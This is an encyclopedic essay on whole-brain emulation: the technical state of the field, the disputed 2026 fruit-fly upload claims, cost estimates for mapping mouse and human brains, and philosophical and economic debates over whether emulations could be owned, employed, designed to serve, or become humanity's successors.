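# The Social Roles and Moral Status of Whole-Brain Emulations

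## What a whole-brain emulation would be and how close one is

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. The popular word for making one is "uploading". No emulation of a human exists. In March 2026 a company announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, and neuroscientists soon objected. Philosophers and economists have been interested in the idea for decades because success would produce a person, or at least something that acts like one, whose whole state is stored in a computer file that others can copy, pause, speed up or delete.

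Much of the later work starts from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It describes the project as scanning the fine structure of a particular brain and building software from the scan that acts, in all essentials, as the brain did. Writers on the subject call the biological human whose brain is scanned the "original." A "copy" is a second emulation started from the same stored state as the first. The economist Robin Hanson, who has written about emulations since the 1990s, uses "spur" for a short-lived copy made for one task and then ended or archived.

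### Emulation, simulation and imitation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run another's programs by reproducing how the other works inside. Sandberg and Bostrom contrast it with simulation, which only has to get the outward results right. In their formal definition, a system has an internal state x that changes by a rule f in response to inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and it produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with state rule F and output rule G, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states, so the match in behaviour cannot be an artefact of a cleverly chosen G.

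No model of a brain is likely to meet this standard strictly. Brains very plausibly contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny differences grow, so the model would diverge from the original however good the scan. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that whatever the emulation does is something the original might have done.

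A chatbot that imitates someone is not a whole-brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the 2008 definition and illustrates it with a counterexample, a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may reproduce the diarist's style and opinions very well, but a diary holds far less information than the brain that wrote it, and many different brains could have produced the same pages. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model will probably make up an answer, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none. A general-purpose AI system trained on text is even further from an emulation, because its text comes from many people and it doesn't reproduce the inner workings of any of them. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* compares such a system to an aeroplane,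 which flies without feathers or flapping.

Sandberg and Bostrom set out six levels of success for brain emulation. Levels 1 and 2 require only data, in the form of an inventory of parts, a complete scan and a database that joins them. At level 3 the model produces activity typical of the species, such as slow-wave sleep. Level 4 requires the species' full range of behaviour and its capacity to learn, and level 5 requires most of the individual's memories and skills. Level 6 has three branches, and how they relate to one another is unclear. The emulation can fill a social role (6a), it has experiences of the kind the original would have had (6b), or it counts as a continuation of the original person (6c). In the extreme case of 6a, people who knew the original could not tell whether the emulation or the original was answering them. A good enough chatbot might manage that for a while without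 meeting levels 3 to 5. Sandberg and Bostrom leave level 6 aside as too poorly understood to plan for, but most disputes about how to treat emulations concern that level.

### From a brain to a running model

Under the plan that Zanichelli and colleagues lay out, work on an emulation would begin while the brain is still alive. Researchers would record as much of its activity as they can, so that they can later check the model against the recordings. The brain then has to die, and technicians fix it chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each section, usually with an electron microscope. Nobody could use these methods to scan a person who then goes on living, which has some bearing on whether an emulation continues a life or begins another.

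The next step is to turn the images into a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. Software aligns the sections and traces each fibre from one to the next, and people then correct its mistakes, which accounts for much of the cost. The experts at the 2007 workshop behind the Oxford report agreed on an imaging resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

Working out how each cell behaves is harder. A connectome shows which neurons connect and at how many points. Electron microscopy shows little about the molecules that determine how strong a connection is or how easily a neuron fires, so modellers have to infer these properties, measure them separately or guess. The simplest common model is the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, which accumulates input, slowly loses it, and fires and resets when the total reaches a threshold. More elaborate models divide each neuron into compartments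 and track its ion channels.

The model then has to run, and it needs a body and surroundings, real or virtual, to provide sensory input and receive its commands. Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory and the speed of links between processors now limit simulations of mammal-sized brains more than raw computing power does.

Whole-brain emulation depends on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. It holds that somewhere between atoms and whole brain regions there is a level of detail below which the particulars don't matter, just as the exact currents in a computer chip don't matter once one knows its logic. If no such level exists, emulation is infeasible. Most of the workshop's participants guessed that this level lay between networks of spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues list the question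 as unresolved and think only experiments on small animals can settle it.

Sandberg and Bostrom also assume that the builders need not understand the brain as a whole, only enough about its parts and how they interact. The builders might know this without learning how the parts give rise to intelligence or consciousness. A laboratory could then have a working emulation of a person but no agreed way to tell what, if anything, it felt.

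### The fruit fly

Connectomes and whole-brain models have come closest together in the fruit fly. In 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. That year Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model built on it in *Nature*. Its neurons are all integrate-and-fire units with the same settings. The strength of each connection depends on the number of synapses, and whether it excites or inhibits depends on which chemical messenger another program predicted. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the network to MN9, a motor neuron that extends the proboscis. In living flies, they then activated the neurons the model had identified. Some predictions held and others failed, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can a brain be run from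 a map of its connections?"), a 2026 Russian article in Троицкий вариант — Наука. The success of some predictions from such a crude model is good evidence that wiring carries a lot of information about function, at least in an insect.

The upload claim came from Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup. On 8 March 2026 its chief executive wrote that the company had made "a real uploaded animal". Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, put its "behavior accuracy" at 91% without giving a method for the figure, and conceded that the fly could not form long-term memories. The company published a much more modest technical account two days later. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the team joined Shiu's brain model to an existing virtual fly body. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the brain model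 updates, and a program reads a handful of the neurons that carry commands from brain to body, turning their activity into instructions such as "walk forward" or "groom". Controllers already trained to imitate real flies then move the legs. The team chose some of the links between neurons and movements by hand, and described the visual activity as somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does.

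Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that the simulated body produces most of the behavior. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn commands into coordinated steps, and Eon's model contains none of them. A three-line script that told the same body to groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video. *The digital sphinx* connected a network based on a nematode's connectome to a virtual fly body and trained the interface between them until the body walked like a fly. Nematodes have no legs, so lifelike movement on a screen is weak evidence that the brain model behind it is accurate. Even Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, which comes from within the emulation community, rejects Eon's description and asks for agreed criteria of success.

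Even if uploading comes in degrees, as Andregg says in his defence, Eon's fly scores low on the field's measures. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a "minimal brain emulation" only if it has, among other things, full plasticity (connections that change with experience), neurons divided into compartments, and several interacting systems of chemical modulation. Eon's fly has fixed connections and point-like neurons, and the company says it largely lacks changes of internal state such as hunger. It also does not reach level 4 on the Oxford ladder, because that level requires learning. The critics have the stronger case, and most of their evidence came from Eon's engineers. The people involved also form a small circle. Shiu belongs to Eon's team and is a co-author of the 2025 report, and Andregg's announcement thanks both Hanson and Sandberg as advisers.

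Published maps have since filled in one of the missing pieces. In June 2026 a team led from Harvard and Princeton published a connectome of a fly's brain and nerve cord together, about 160,000 neurons in all. Local circuits near the body part involved control many behaviours, with no central hub in the brain, according to the press release *Researchers Publish First Complete Connectome of Fruit Fly Brain and ‘Spinal Cord’*, carried by Business News This Week. That is a problem for anyone hoping to leave most of the body out of an emulation. On 3 September, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. It has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call it the largest brain map so far by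 number of neurons. Assembling it took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

The male map is free to download, and within days people had posted videos of fly brains playing video games and trading cryptocurrency. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at the code behind those he could trace and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. One reason is that the map gives the number of synapses between two neurons but omits their exact strength, their delays and the electrical properties of the cells. Another is that most of the demonstrations don't run the full loop from sensation to movement. The fly in the rhythm game *Beat Saber* was trained on a single track, could not play others and made little use of its eyes. In other projects, the behavior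 came mainly from a flexible program trained on top of the connectome. Mineault also says that virtual fly brains are not conscious, but gaps in the wiring data alone cannot establish that, and Andregg holds that nobody knows what his fly experiences.

### Mice and people

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, about 500 times as many as a fly has. The largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has densely reconstructed is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. Proofreaders have checked only a small fraction of those neurons.

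Estimates of what the rest would cost vary widely. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, put imaging a whole mouse brain at $200–300 million and proofreading it at $7–21 billion, with up to 17 years of work. The Asimov Press essay that cites those figures now puts the whole job at $100 million and about five years. Its estimate relies on three advances: a gel that swells tissue until ordinary light can resolve the connections, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and PATHFINDER, an AI tracing tool from Google.

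Spread over a mouse brain's 70 million neurons, Wellcome's figures come to between $100 and $300 per neuron, and the newer estimate comes to about $1.40. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that recent work on larval zebrafish cost roughly $100 per neuron, down from $16,500 for the original worm connectome, so a further seventyfold fall is conceivable. No project has yet shown such a low cost on a whole mammalian brain, whose neurons are bigger and more tangled than a fish larva's. Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. That would be sooner than even the optimistic estimate allows for mapping the brain.

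Human brains have about 86 billion neurons. At $1.40 per neuron, mapping a human connectome would cost about $120 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of the whole brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or more than two billion terabytes. The largest human sample mapped down to its synapses is about a cubic millimetre, roughly 0.00007% of the brain, and proofreaders have completed 104 of its neurons.

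Very large brain simulations already exist, but their size can give a misleading impression of how close emulation is. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120th of natural speed, so it must have taken about ten hours to run. But the researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan, which cannot show individual cells, and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of its real number of synapses. A later model of the mouse cortex, described in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*, has nearly 10 million neurons and more biological detail, but its makers built it from general databases of cell types and connections, not from a scan of one mouse's brain. Both are simulations in the Oxford sense, and the "digital twin"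 of the human brain planned at Stanford probably would be too. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the project would train a model on data that scientists plan to collect over five years.

Recording brain activity may be a bigger obstacle than money, because it has to be done while the animal is alive, whereas dead tissue can be stored for years before it is imaged. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once, and in mice the record is about a million, or 1% of the brain. For a human brain, modellers would have to infer almost all of the cells' behaviour from structure, which Zanichelli and colleagues consider an unsolved problem even in small animals. The Asimov Press essay still calls it plausible that its readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer, within a few decades. Januszewski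 and Jain, who make brain maps, call modelling the human brain "out of reach" and give no date.

### The terms of the argument

Consciousness here means having experiences, such as the taste of sugar or the feeling of fear, which a thermostat presumably does not have. An emulation could behave exactly as its original did, and even hold a job, while people remained unsure whether it had any experiences. Many who expect that it would are functionalists, who hold that mental states depend on what the parts of a system do and not on its substrate, the material they are made of. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that their programme needs no strong assumption of this kind up to level 6a.

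A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Torturing a dog wrongs the dog, while smashing a laptop may wrong its owner but not the laptop. Philosophers disagree about where moral status comes from. Many point to the capacity to suffer, others to reason or to having plans and attachments of one's own, so they would disagree about an emulation that planned and reasoned but felt nothing. Andregg treats his fly as a possible holder of moral status when he promises it a rich environment and says that people who build such beings have to care about them.

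Legal personhood is different because legislatures and courts confer it. A legal person is anyone or anything the law recognises as having rights and duties. Companies, which are not thought to have feelings, are legal persons of a limited kind. They can own property and sue, but they cannot vote. Slave codes denied most legal rights to people with full moral status. A legislature could therefore grant emulations some legal rights without deciding whether they are conscious, and could also withhold rights from beings who deserve them.

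Views on the place of emulations among biological humans fall roughly into five camps. The first sees them as servants who would do most of the world's work for the benefit of others. The second expects them to become humanity's rulers or successors, and a few of its members would welcome that. The third considers an emulation to be the original person, still alive after the body is gone, with a claim to the same name, property and family. The fourth regards emulations as new people, whoever their originals were, and wants them to have the same rights as everyone else. The fifth thinks that nobody should create human emulations, or that the law should deny them personhood if somebody does. It matters to ask early which camp is right, because once emulations are common, both they and their owners will have a lot to lose from any change in the rules.

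## Emulations as servants

People who expect emulations to work for the benefit of others may have any of three arrangements in mind. An emulation might be property, on the view that it is a program and not a person. It might be a person who sells its labour, as employees do now. Or it might be a person whom someone has selected or altered so that it wants to serve. An objection to one arrangement may not apply to the others. For example, owning a mindless program is not slavery, and paying a fair wage does not answer the objection that someone designed the worker to be content with it.

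### Emulations as property

The best argument for owning emulations is that they wouldn't be conscious, so owning them would wrong nobody. The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, doesn't think emulations would be conscious. In *Slavery in the Age of Em* (2016), he predicts that a large majority of them would in effect be slaves. He calls this a great outcome, since humans would be rich and safe and emulations would feel no more than paper does in a shredder. If he is right about consciousness, it is hard to see what could be wrong with owning an emulation, except perhaps the effect on the owner's character.

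But Caplan also expects owners to motivate emulations by threatening them with horrible pain, which would work only if emulations reacted to the prospect of pain as humans do. An emulation might react this way and still feel nothing. But it would remember earlier punishments and beg its owner to stop, and the owner's only reason to think this didn't matter would be a disputed theory of consciousness.

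In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) describe the dilemma posed by any artificial being of this kind. Treating it as a person could one day mean letting five humans die in a fire to save six machines that feel nothing, while treating it as a thing could mean committing slavery and murder. Schwitzgebel and Garza therefore advise against making artificial beings whose claim to human-level consideration is unclear. Their advice is a reason not to own emulations, even for someone who thinks Caplan is probably right.

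Another argument for ownership is that people own what they make. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) that people fully own their robots because they determine the robots' goals, either directly or by deciding how the robots will learn. By "slaves" she means servants that people own, not enslaved humans. She worries that people who mistake robots for persons will give them time and affection that other people need, and that institutions will blame robots for harm the institutions are responsible for.

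Bryson's ground for ownership doesn't fit emulations, because the engineers who scan a brain copy the original's goals without choosing them and may not even know what they are. She also holds that it would be wrong to build robots to which people have the same obligations as they have to persons. In *Clones should not be slaves*, Bryson (2015) considers the artificial workers of Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* and the film *Blade Runner* to be modified clones rather than robots. She argues that they would inherit the trouble apes have with being subordinate, so owning them would be unethical and would damage them permanently. An accurate emulation of a human brain would inherit the same trouble.

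In a March 2016 update, Bryson argues that nobody should own a moral subject, but people will in practice own whatever they manufacture, so they should not manufacture moral subjects. Her position therefore applies to emulations as advice against making them. She has also dropped the line about slaves from her talks because she decided that nobody can use the word without invoking its human history.

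People who create emulations may even owe them more than they owe strangers. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue that if artificial beings owe their existence to humans, humans probably have additional duties to them. Similarly, bringing a child into the world gives parents obligations to the child but no right to sell the child.

### Free workers and the temptation to enslave them

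The best case for regarding emulations as free workers comes from Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), a book-length forecast of an economy run by emulations. His blog post *The Future of Slavery* (July 2016) restates his expectation that the first emulations will come from volunteers with high incomes at the peak of their careers, in a world that forbids slavery. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he says competition would favour whichever combination of person, training and mental adjustment gets the most done per minute of the emulation's own time. Employers would therefore make many copies of people who are good at their jobs and willing to work hard.

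Suppose an accountant who likes accounting is emulated. The emulation goes on doing accounts for pay, and seems to have no more to complain about than the original did. In *The ethics of robot servitude*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2007) thinks that artificial persons who choose to serve humans, when many other lives are open to them, raise no moral problem. He compares them to humans who devote their energy to the good of whales.

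However, the accountant must be able to refuse, and Caplan argues that she could not. He claims that most humans, and so their legal systems, would not see emulations as human, because sympathy evolved to help humans cooperate and extends only weakly to other animals. At the start, humans would decide which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies wake up in. Law and morality aside, he thinks an owner's only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is not knowing how much they can do. An owner of emulations could find out by running a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, then threaten every other copy with pain if it falls short. He expects human control to last, because treating emulations well would cost more and more as their economy grew, and because owners would have bred them for docility.

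In a follow-up, Caplan (2016) predicted that people would treat emulations worse than animals, and more like video game characters. He cited episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which people's attitudes reverse when they learn that a human-looking figure is a machine. That is thin evidence, and films such as *A.I.* have won audiences' sympathy for robots.

Hanson's argument is mainly about efficiency. *The Future of Slavery* treats control over a worker's pain, actions and income as separate rights, which an owner can hold in different combinations. Under full control, which Hanson associates with galleys, mines and cotton fields, the owner directs almost everything and uses pain to enforce it. Under mixed control, the worker decides many of the details, is rarely punished and keeps some of the earnings. Owners used mixed control more often when the work took judgement, or when slaves could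 easily escape or sabotage it. A worker may also owe the owner a debt but otherwise choose a job and a home, or may buy back all the rights. Hanson expects full control to be inefficient for most emulations because their jobs would be complex. He thinks debt would give employers nearly everything else that slavery could.

Because the first scans would destroy the brain, Hanson argues in *Caplan Debate Status*, the people scanned must either expect decent treatment as emulations or die against their will. Caplan says that docile slaves are more profitable because owners needn't spend anything on frightening them. Hanson replies in *My Caplan Turing Test* that docility would matter so much only if rebellions were frequent and expensive, and that it suits few jobs that require creativity or initiative. Docile or not, he argues, slaves would be at a disadvantage against free workers.

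The economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, calls Hanson's historical review a bit too quick and some of its statements simply wrong. The review puts slaves at about 10% of the population in the American South, for instance, but the 1860 census counted about a third of the people in the slave states as enslaved. These errors don't undermine the point about complex work, which Peter McCluskey strengthens in a comment under Caplan's post. If emulations run so fast that three or four of their years pass in a human day, an owner who checks on them daily can supervise very little. McCluskey adds that Caplan's trial copies would reveal a worker's true abilities only if tasks stayed much the same for long periods.

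Hanson weakens his case more by conceding that, if the law allowed slavery, one productive emulation in an owner's hands could supply the copies for a whole slave sector. The expectations of the first volunteers would protect nobody once attitudes changed, which he admits they might, or once somebody stole a file. He is more convincing against Caplan's claim that emulations would be docile and have little human personality, for which Caplan offered no research on what makes workers productive. But even if slavery were inefficient in most jobs, there could still be a great many slaves. In an earlier exchange, which Caplan (2016) quotes, Hanson said he had been careful not to claim that emulations would not be slaves. Their freedom would depend on the law and on whether an emulation that quits can afford to keep running, given how copying may affect wages and who owns the computers.

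### People who want to serve

Petersen defends what he calls engineered robot servitude, building and employing non-human persons designed to want to do tasks that humans find unpleasant. He accepts that such robots would be people, that enslaving them would be wrong and that nobody could own them. But he argues that slavery requires forcing someone to work against their will, and a robot that has wanted to do laundry since its first moment does it willingly. He compares it to a retriever, which people bred to enjoy fetching. Stopping the dog from fetching would be unkind, and he sees no reason why making it more intelligent should change that.

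Petersen's *Designing People to Serve* (2011) argues in steps, using an imaginary machine, the Person-o-Matic, that makes people of flesh or metal to order. One button makes an ordinary child from a couple's DNA, which is not very different from what fertility clinics already do. Others make people with an unusual love of vegetables or mathematics, people whose greatest pleasure is helping others, and finally people who love washing and folding clothes. Petersen says that evolution might one day produce humans with strong tastes for art or for helping, and that nobody would call them unfree. The machine could make a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of such a person. If the duplicate is as free as the original, then being designed doesn't make a person unfree, and it shouldn't matter whether the person was designed to love sculpture or laundry.

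Many people would reply that a life of laundry is a poor one. Petersen answers with the non-identity problem, a puzzle about acts that determine who will exist. If the maker had pressed the button for a sculptor, a different person would have existed, so the launderer has not lost a better life. Making a launderer instead of a sculptor may still be worse for the world, but making a launderer in addition to a sculptor only adds a contented life. If adding that life were wrong because better lives are possible, humans ought to stop having children as soon as the machine could make people capable of higher pleasures than humans are.

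Petersen admits that this reasoning leads towards what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller and very happy one. He offers no solution. In the later chapter he says he sometimes can't shake the feeling that there is something "ethically fishy" about pressing the buttons he has defended.

His defence applies poorly to emulations because he restricts it to persons designed from scratch, whereas an emulation comes from a scan of someone who already had desires. He says that giving an existing person servile desires against that person's will is uncontroversially wrong. An employer who edits the scan before running it could say that the emulation never had other desires, but that excuse works only if the emulation is a new person rather than a continuation of the original.

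Petersen's response to the comparison with breeding human servants also fits emulations less well than robots. Petersen argues that every explanation of why breeding such servants would be wrong either fails or depends on something that robots lack, such as a natural human way of flourishing, or parents with a stake in how the child turns out. An emulation has a human mind, and often the original's family. Some critics also fear that living with willing servants would make people callous towards everyone else. Part of Petersen's reply is that a laundry robot might look like a large laundry bin, but an emulation would talk like a human and perhaps look like one on a screen.

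Selection without editing is easier to defend. The accountant acquired her tastes in the ordinary way, and nobody has tampered with them. The new part is that an employer can choose her out of millions and then make as many copies of her as he likes.

### Autonomy and self-respect

Bales (2024) argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that making a willing servant wrongs it, however happy it is. He begins with the Deltas, the servile caste in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Their keepers show them flowers when they are babies and then give them electric shocks, so that they won't grow up with a love of nature, which would be no use to the factories. To see whether anything is wrong without the cruelty, Bales imagines an artificial servant about as sophisticated as a human, which is happy, free to leave and never asked to do anything immoral. It has wanted to serve since it began to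 exist, and it has no desires unrelated to serving. He argues that making it would still impair its autonomy, its ability to govern itself.

A servant that vacuums only because someone else would like a clean room has no aims of its own, which is part of the problem. Bales compares it to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see, though even she has some wishes of her own. Someone who gives her own agency so little weight lacks self-respect, which Bales takes to be a condition of autonomy.

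The rest of the problem is where the desires came from. Bales borrows a story from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which a dean hypnotises Beth, who is happy but not industrious, until her mind matches that of Ann, a hard-working graduate student. Only Ann seems to govern herself, so autonomy must depend partly on a person's history. On Bales's account, such manipulation is wrong because it disrespects someone's agency. A maker who directs a new person's whole agency towards the maker's own wants shows the same disrespect.

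Petersen had published answers to much of this thirteen years earlier. On his view, hypnotising Beth is wrong because she already wanted other things, whereas the launderer never did. He also argues that the makers don't use the launderer merely as a means, because they respect its aims. If the laundry ran out, they would even owe it clothes dirtied just so that it could wash them. His launderer also likes clean clothes for their own sake, not because somebody else wants them. Bales accepts that his complaint about borrowed aims applies only to servants whose goal is service itself, so against the launderer he has to rely on the argument from origins.

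That argument requires Bales to defeat the non-identity reply, and he largely does. If a husband changes his wife's restaurant order while she is away from the table because he thinks she should eat something healthier, he can wrong her even if she ends up no worse off. Bales also uses the philosopher Gregory Kavka's case of a couple who have a child solely to sell it into slavery. The child would not otherwise exist and may have a life worth living, yet the couple surely do wrong. But Kavka's child will have to work whether it wants to or not, and Petersen condemns forced labour too, so the case doesn't show that anyone has wronged a contented launderer. Bales and Petersen still disagree about whether being made for another's purposes is an injury in itself. Bales claims only that it gives a strong reason against making such servants, one that other reasons might outweigh.

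For emulations, a lot depends on how the employer gets a willing worker. An employer who edits a scan without the original's consent, until it wants only to serve, does roughly what the dean did to Beth, and Bales and Petersen would both object. The accountant keeps her friends, her hobbies and her bad moods, and no employer planted her desires. Bales's objections mostly don't apply to her, except that she exists for an employer's convenience. An employer who runs thousands of copies through different training and keeps the most compliant is more troubling, because he could end up with something close to an edited servant without editing anyone.

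Schwitzgebel and Garza say that artificial beings with human-level moral status should be designed to have self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than those their makers might impose. They are most concerned about servants who cheerfully sacrifice themselves for their creators' benefit, because the cheerfulness would make it easier for owners to hold the convenient belief that they were doing nothing wrong.

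Petersen agrees with them in part, because he thinks it wrong to design a person who craves tasks that endanger it. He also thinks that a real person can reflect on its desires and reject them, and that forcing a launderer to continue after it had rejected its desire to do laundry would be slavery. But he expects such a rejection to be about as unlikely as a human giving up food or sex. A right to leave would then make almost no difference to the employer, who could choose or design people who would never use it. Schwitzgebel and Garza demand a more substantial freedom, in which the worker must be able to take other ways of living seriously.

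An unedited scan of an ordinary adult already meets both their demands as well as the original did. In practice, the demands would therefore limit what employers may edit and whether they may keep an emulation from ever hearing of another kind of life. Petersen would accept some such caution. He recommends erring on the safe side while the question remains disputed, because people who stand to gain from having servants have a strong incentive to conclude that it is permissible.

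### A promise made before the scan

Suppose a woman agrees that her emulation will work for a company for ten years. In return, the company pays for the brain scan, which kills her. The emulation wakes, remembers signing the contract and refuses to work.

If the emulation is a new person, it has promised nothing, even though it remembers making the promise. The woman could no more commit it to ten years' work than the miller's daughter could rightfully promise her firstborn to Rumpelstiltskin. Petersen uses the fairy tale to show how awkward the non-identity problem is. Without the promise, the daughter would not have married the king and the child would never have existed, so she seems to have harmed nobody. The company could make the same argument about the emulation, which exists only because of the contract, but the argument doesn't excuse Kavka's couple, who could make it about their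 child.

If the emulation is the same woman, she made the promise and has had the benefit of the scan, so she may do wrong by breaking it. But that doesn't entitle the company to make her work. When an employee breaks a contract by quitting, courts in common-law countries may award the employer compensation, but they will not usually order the employee back to work. Petersen's principles also rule out forcing her, because he counts it as slavery to force a task on someone who has renounced it, even someone designed to love it.

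Hanson is more relaxed about such contracts. He points out that people have often sold their labour for a fixed term, as apprentices and indentured servants did, and he sees no strong objection when they chose it freely. He also says that debt should be enough for employers, and this contract could at most leave the woman in debt. The company might fairly ask her to repay the cost of the scan, provided she can choose how to earn the money. If she owed so much that she could repay it only by working for the company, she would be back in the servitude she had refused.

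Even the debt is open to question, because she agreed without knowing what life as an emulation would be like. She might live through ten years while only a few days passed for the company. If the company started a hundred copies, each would remember agreeing to ten years, although she may have expected only one emulation.

The company could try to prevent a refusal by asking the woman to consent to editing as well, so that the emulation wakes up eager to work. Petersen's ban on altering existing people would not apply, because it covers only changes against their will and she would have agreed to this one. Bales's objection would still apply if the editing left the emulation with no desires except to serve and no way to change that. If the emulation is a different person from the woman, her consent would not justify editing it.

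A company that didn't want to edit an emulation could shut down each copy that refused, restart from the stored file and change the welcome speech until a copy agreed. That copy would know nothing of the earlier refusals. Its agreement would be worth very little, so a law requiring emulations to consent after waking would also have to limit how many times an employer may ask.

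## Emulations as rulers or successors

Hanson forecasts a world in which emulations do nearly all the work and make most of the decisions, and biological humans are a small, slow minority. He expects this even though an employer who can restart an emulated worker until she agrees seems to hold all the power. Ordinary lending, hiring and copying would be enough to bring it about, without a plan or a rebellion. Hanson regards emulations as humanity's descendants and is fairly calm about this prospect. Caplan doubts the forecast but thinks human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened, however many emulations survived.

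### Why copying lowers wages

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) describes a hypothetical uploaded contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would have her skills and memories but none of her possessions, and would have to find its own job. She is indifferent to having a double, so she agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. That depends on whether its wages would cover a minimum standard of living. If wages are well above the minimum, the copy could even start out in debt for its hardware and still be glad to exist.

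The same reasoning applies to each further copy until the wage falls to her minimum. Even if most emulated lawyers refused to copy themselves on these terms, the few who accepted could supply the whole market. A copy can start work the day it is made, without the two decades of care and schooling a child needs before practising law.

Copying could push wages down to the cost of running an emulation, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 10,000 human lawyers earn $100 an hour, and an emulated lawyer costs $10 an hour to run, including computer rental, electricity and cooling. Suppose also that clients always spend $1 million an hour on legal work, so that doubling the number of lawyers halves the wage. The first copy earns about $90 an hour more than it costs. With 20,000 lawyers the wage is $50, and with 50,000 it is $20. At 100,000 lawyers the wage is $10, which only covers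 an emulation's running costs, so making more copies is no longer profitable. Clients now get ten times as much legal work for the same money. If emulations have replaced all the human lawyers by then, the $1 million an hour that the humans used to earn goes to the owners of the computers and power stations.

Wages might not fall quite so far. *The Age of Em* predicts that almost all wages will settle within about a factor of four of the cost of running an emulation, once a thousand scanned humans are competing for jobs. In the example, where running an emulation costs $10 an hour, wages could be as high as $40, which a human lawyer might be able to live on. But if better computers cut the running cost to $1 an hour, wages would be $4 or less, which probably wouldn't cover a human's living expenses.

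Competition would also affect what the emulations were like. Hanson expects lenders to seek out capable people who value life even when it is hard and will work for very little, because they are the most likely to repay. Lineages that spent money on what he calls frills would lose ground to those that invested it in more copies or better skills. Emulations who dreaded the end of a copy would also lose ground to those who thought it no worse than forgetting a party at which they had been drunk. Raising children would rarely be profitable. If uploading were expensive and copying cheap, billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all the jobs.

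Hanson also expects the economy to grow enormously faster, because factories could produce workers as quickly as they produce machines. He estimates that it would double every month. One reason he gives is that a 3D printer can already print about half of its own parts in three days. Another is that farming economies grew much faster than foraging ones, and industrial economies much faster again, so the next era might bring a similar jump. In a critique of the book on Econlib, Caplan calls monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim". He argues that zoning rules, scarce natural resources and any crucial job that emulations do badly would slow growth, and says he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the annual growth rate. Caplan's argument is stronger, since the parts a printer can't make include its electronics, which are much harder to produce. But wages would fall even without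 monthly doubling, as long as copies were cheap and employers were free to hire them.

### Living on capital

Biological humans would start out owning everything. Hanson argues that nearly all of them could gain from the change, because total wealth would rise even as their wages collapsed. Someone with shares in the firms that lend to uploads could stop working and grow richer every year. Hanson suggests that people prepare by spreading their savings widely, and that financial firms let workers trade part of their future wages for shares in a fund. If the economy did double every month, $1,000 in a fund that kept pace would become about $4 million in a year.

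Hanson told Gizmodo that most humans would need stocks, property or patents to survive, and that those without them "may or may not get charity from other humans." Charity from emulations might mainly be an offer to become one. In the 1994 essay he says that politicians who felt forced to act should tax uploads and copies rather than ban them, and give the money to those who had lost out. He concedes in a footnote that, if one counts each copy separately, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

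Humans living on investments would not necessarily have lost power. *The Age of Em* describes them as comfortably retired at the margins of emulation society, but Caplan replies that people who own most of the world's assets are not marginal. In his view, robots would dominate humans no more than ordinary employees dominate shareholders.

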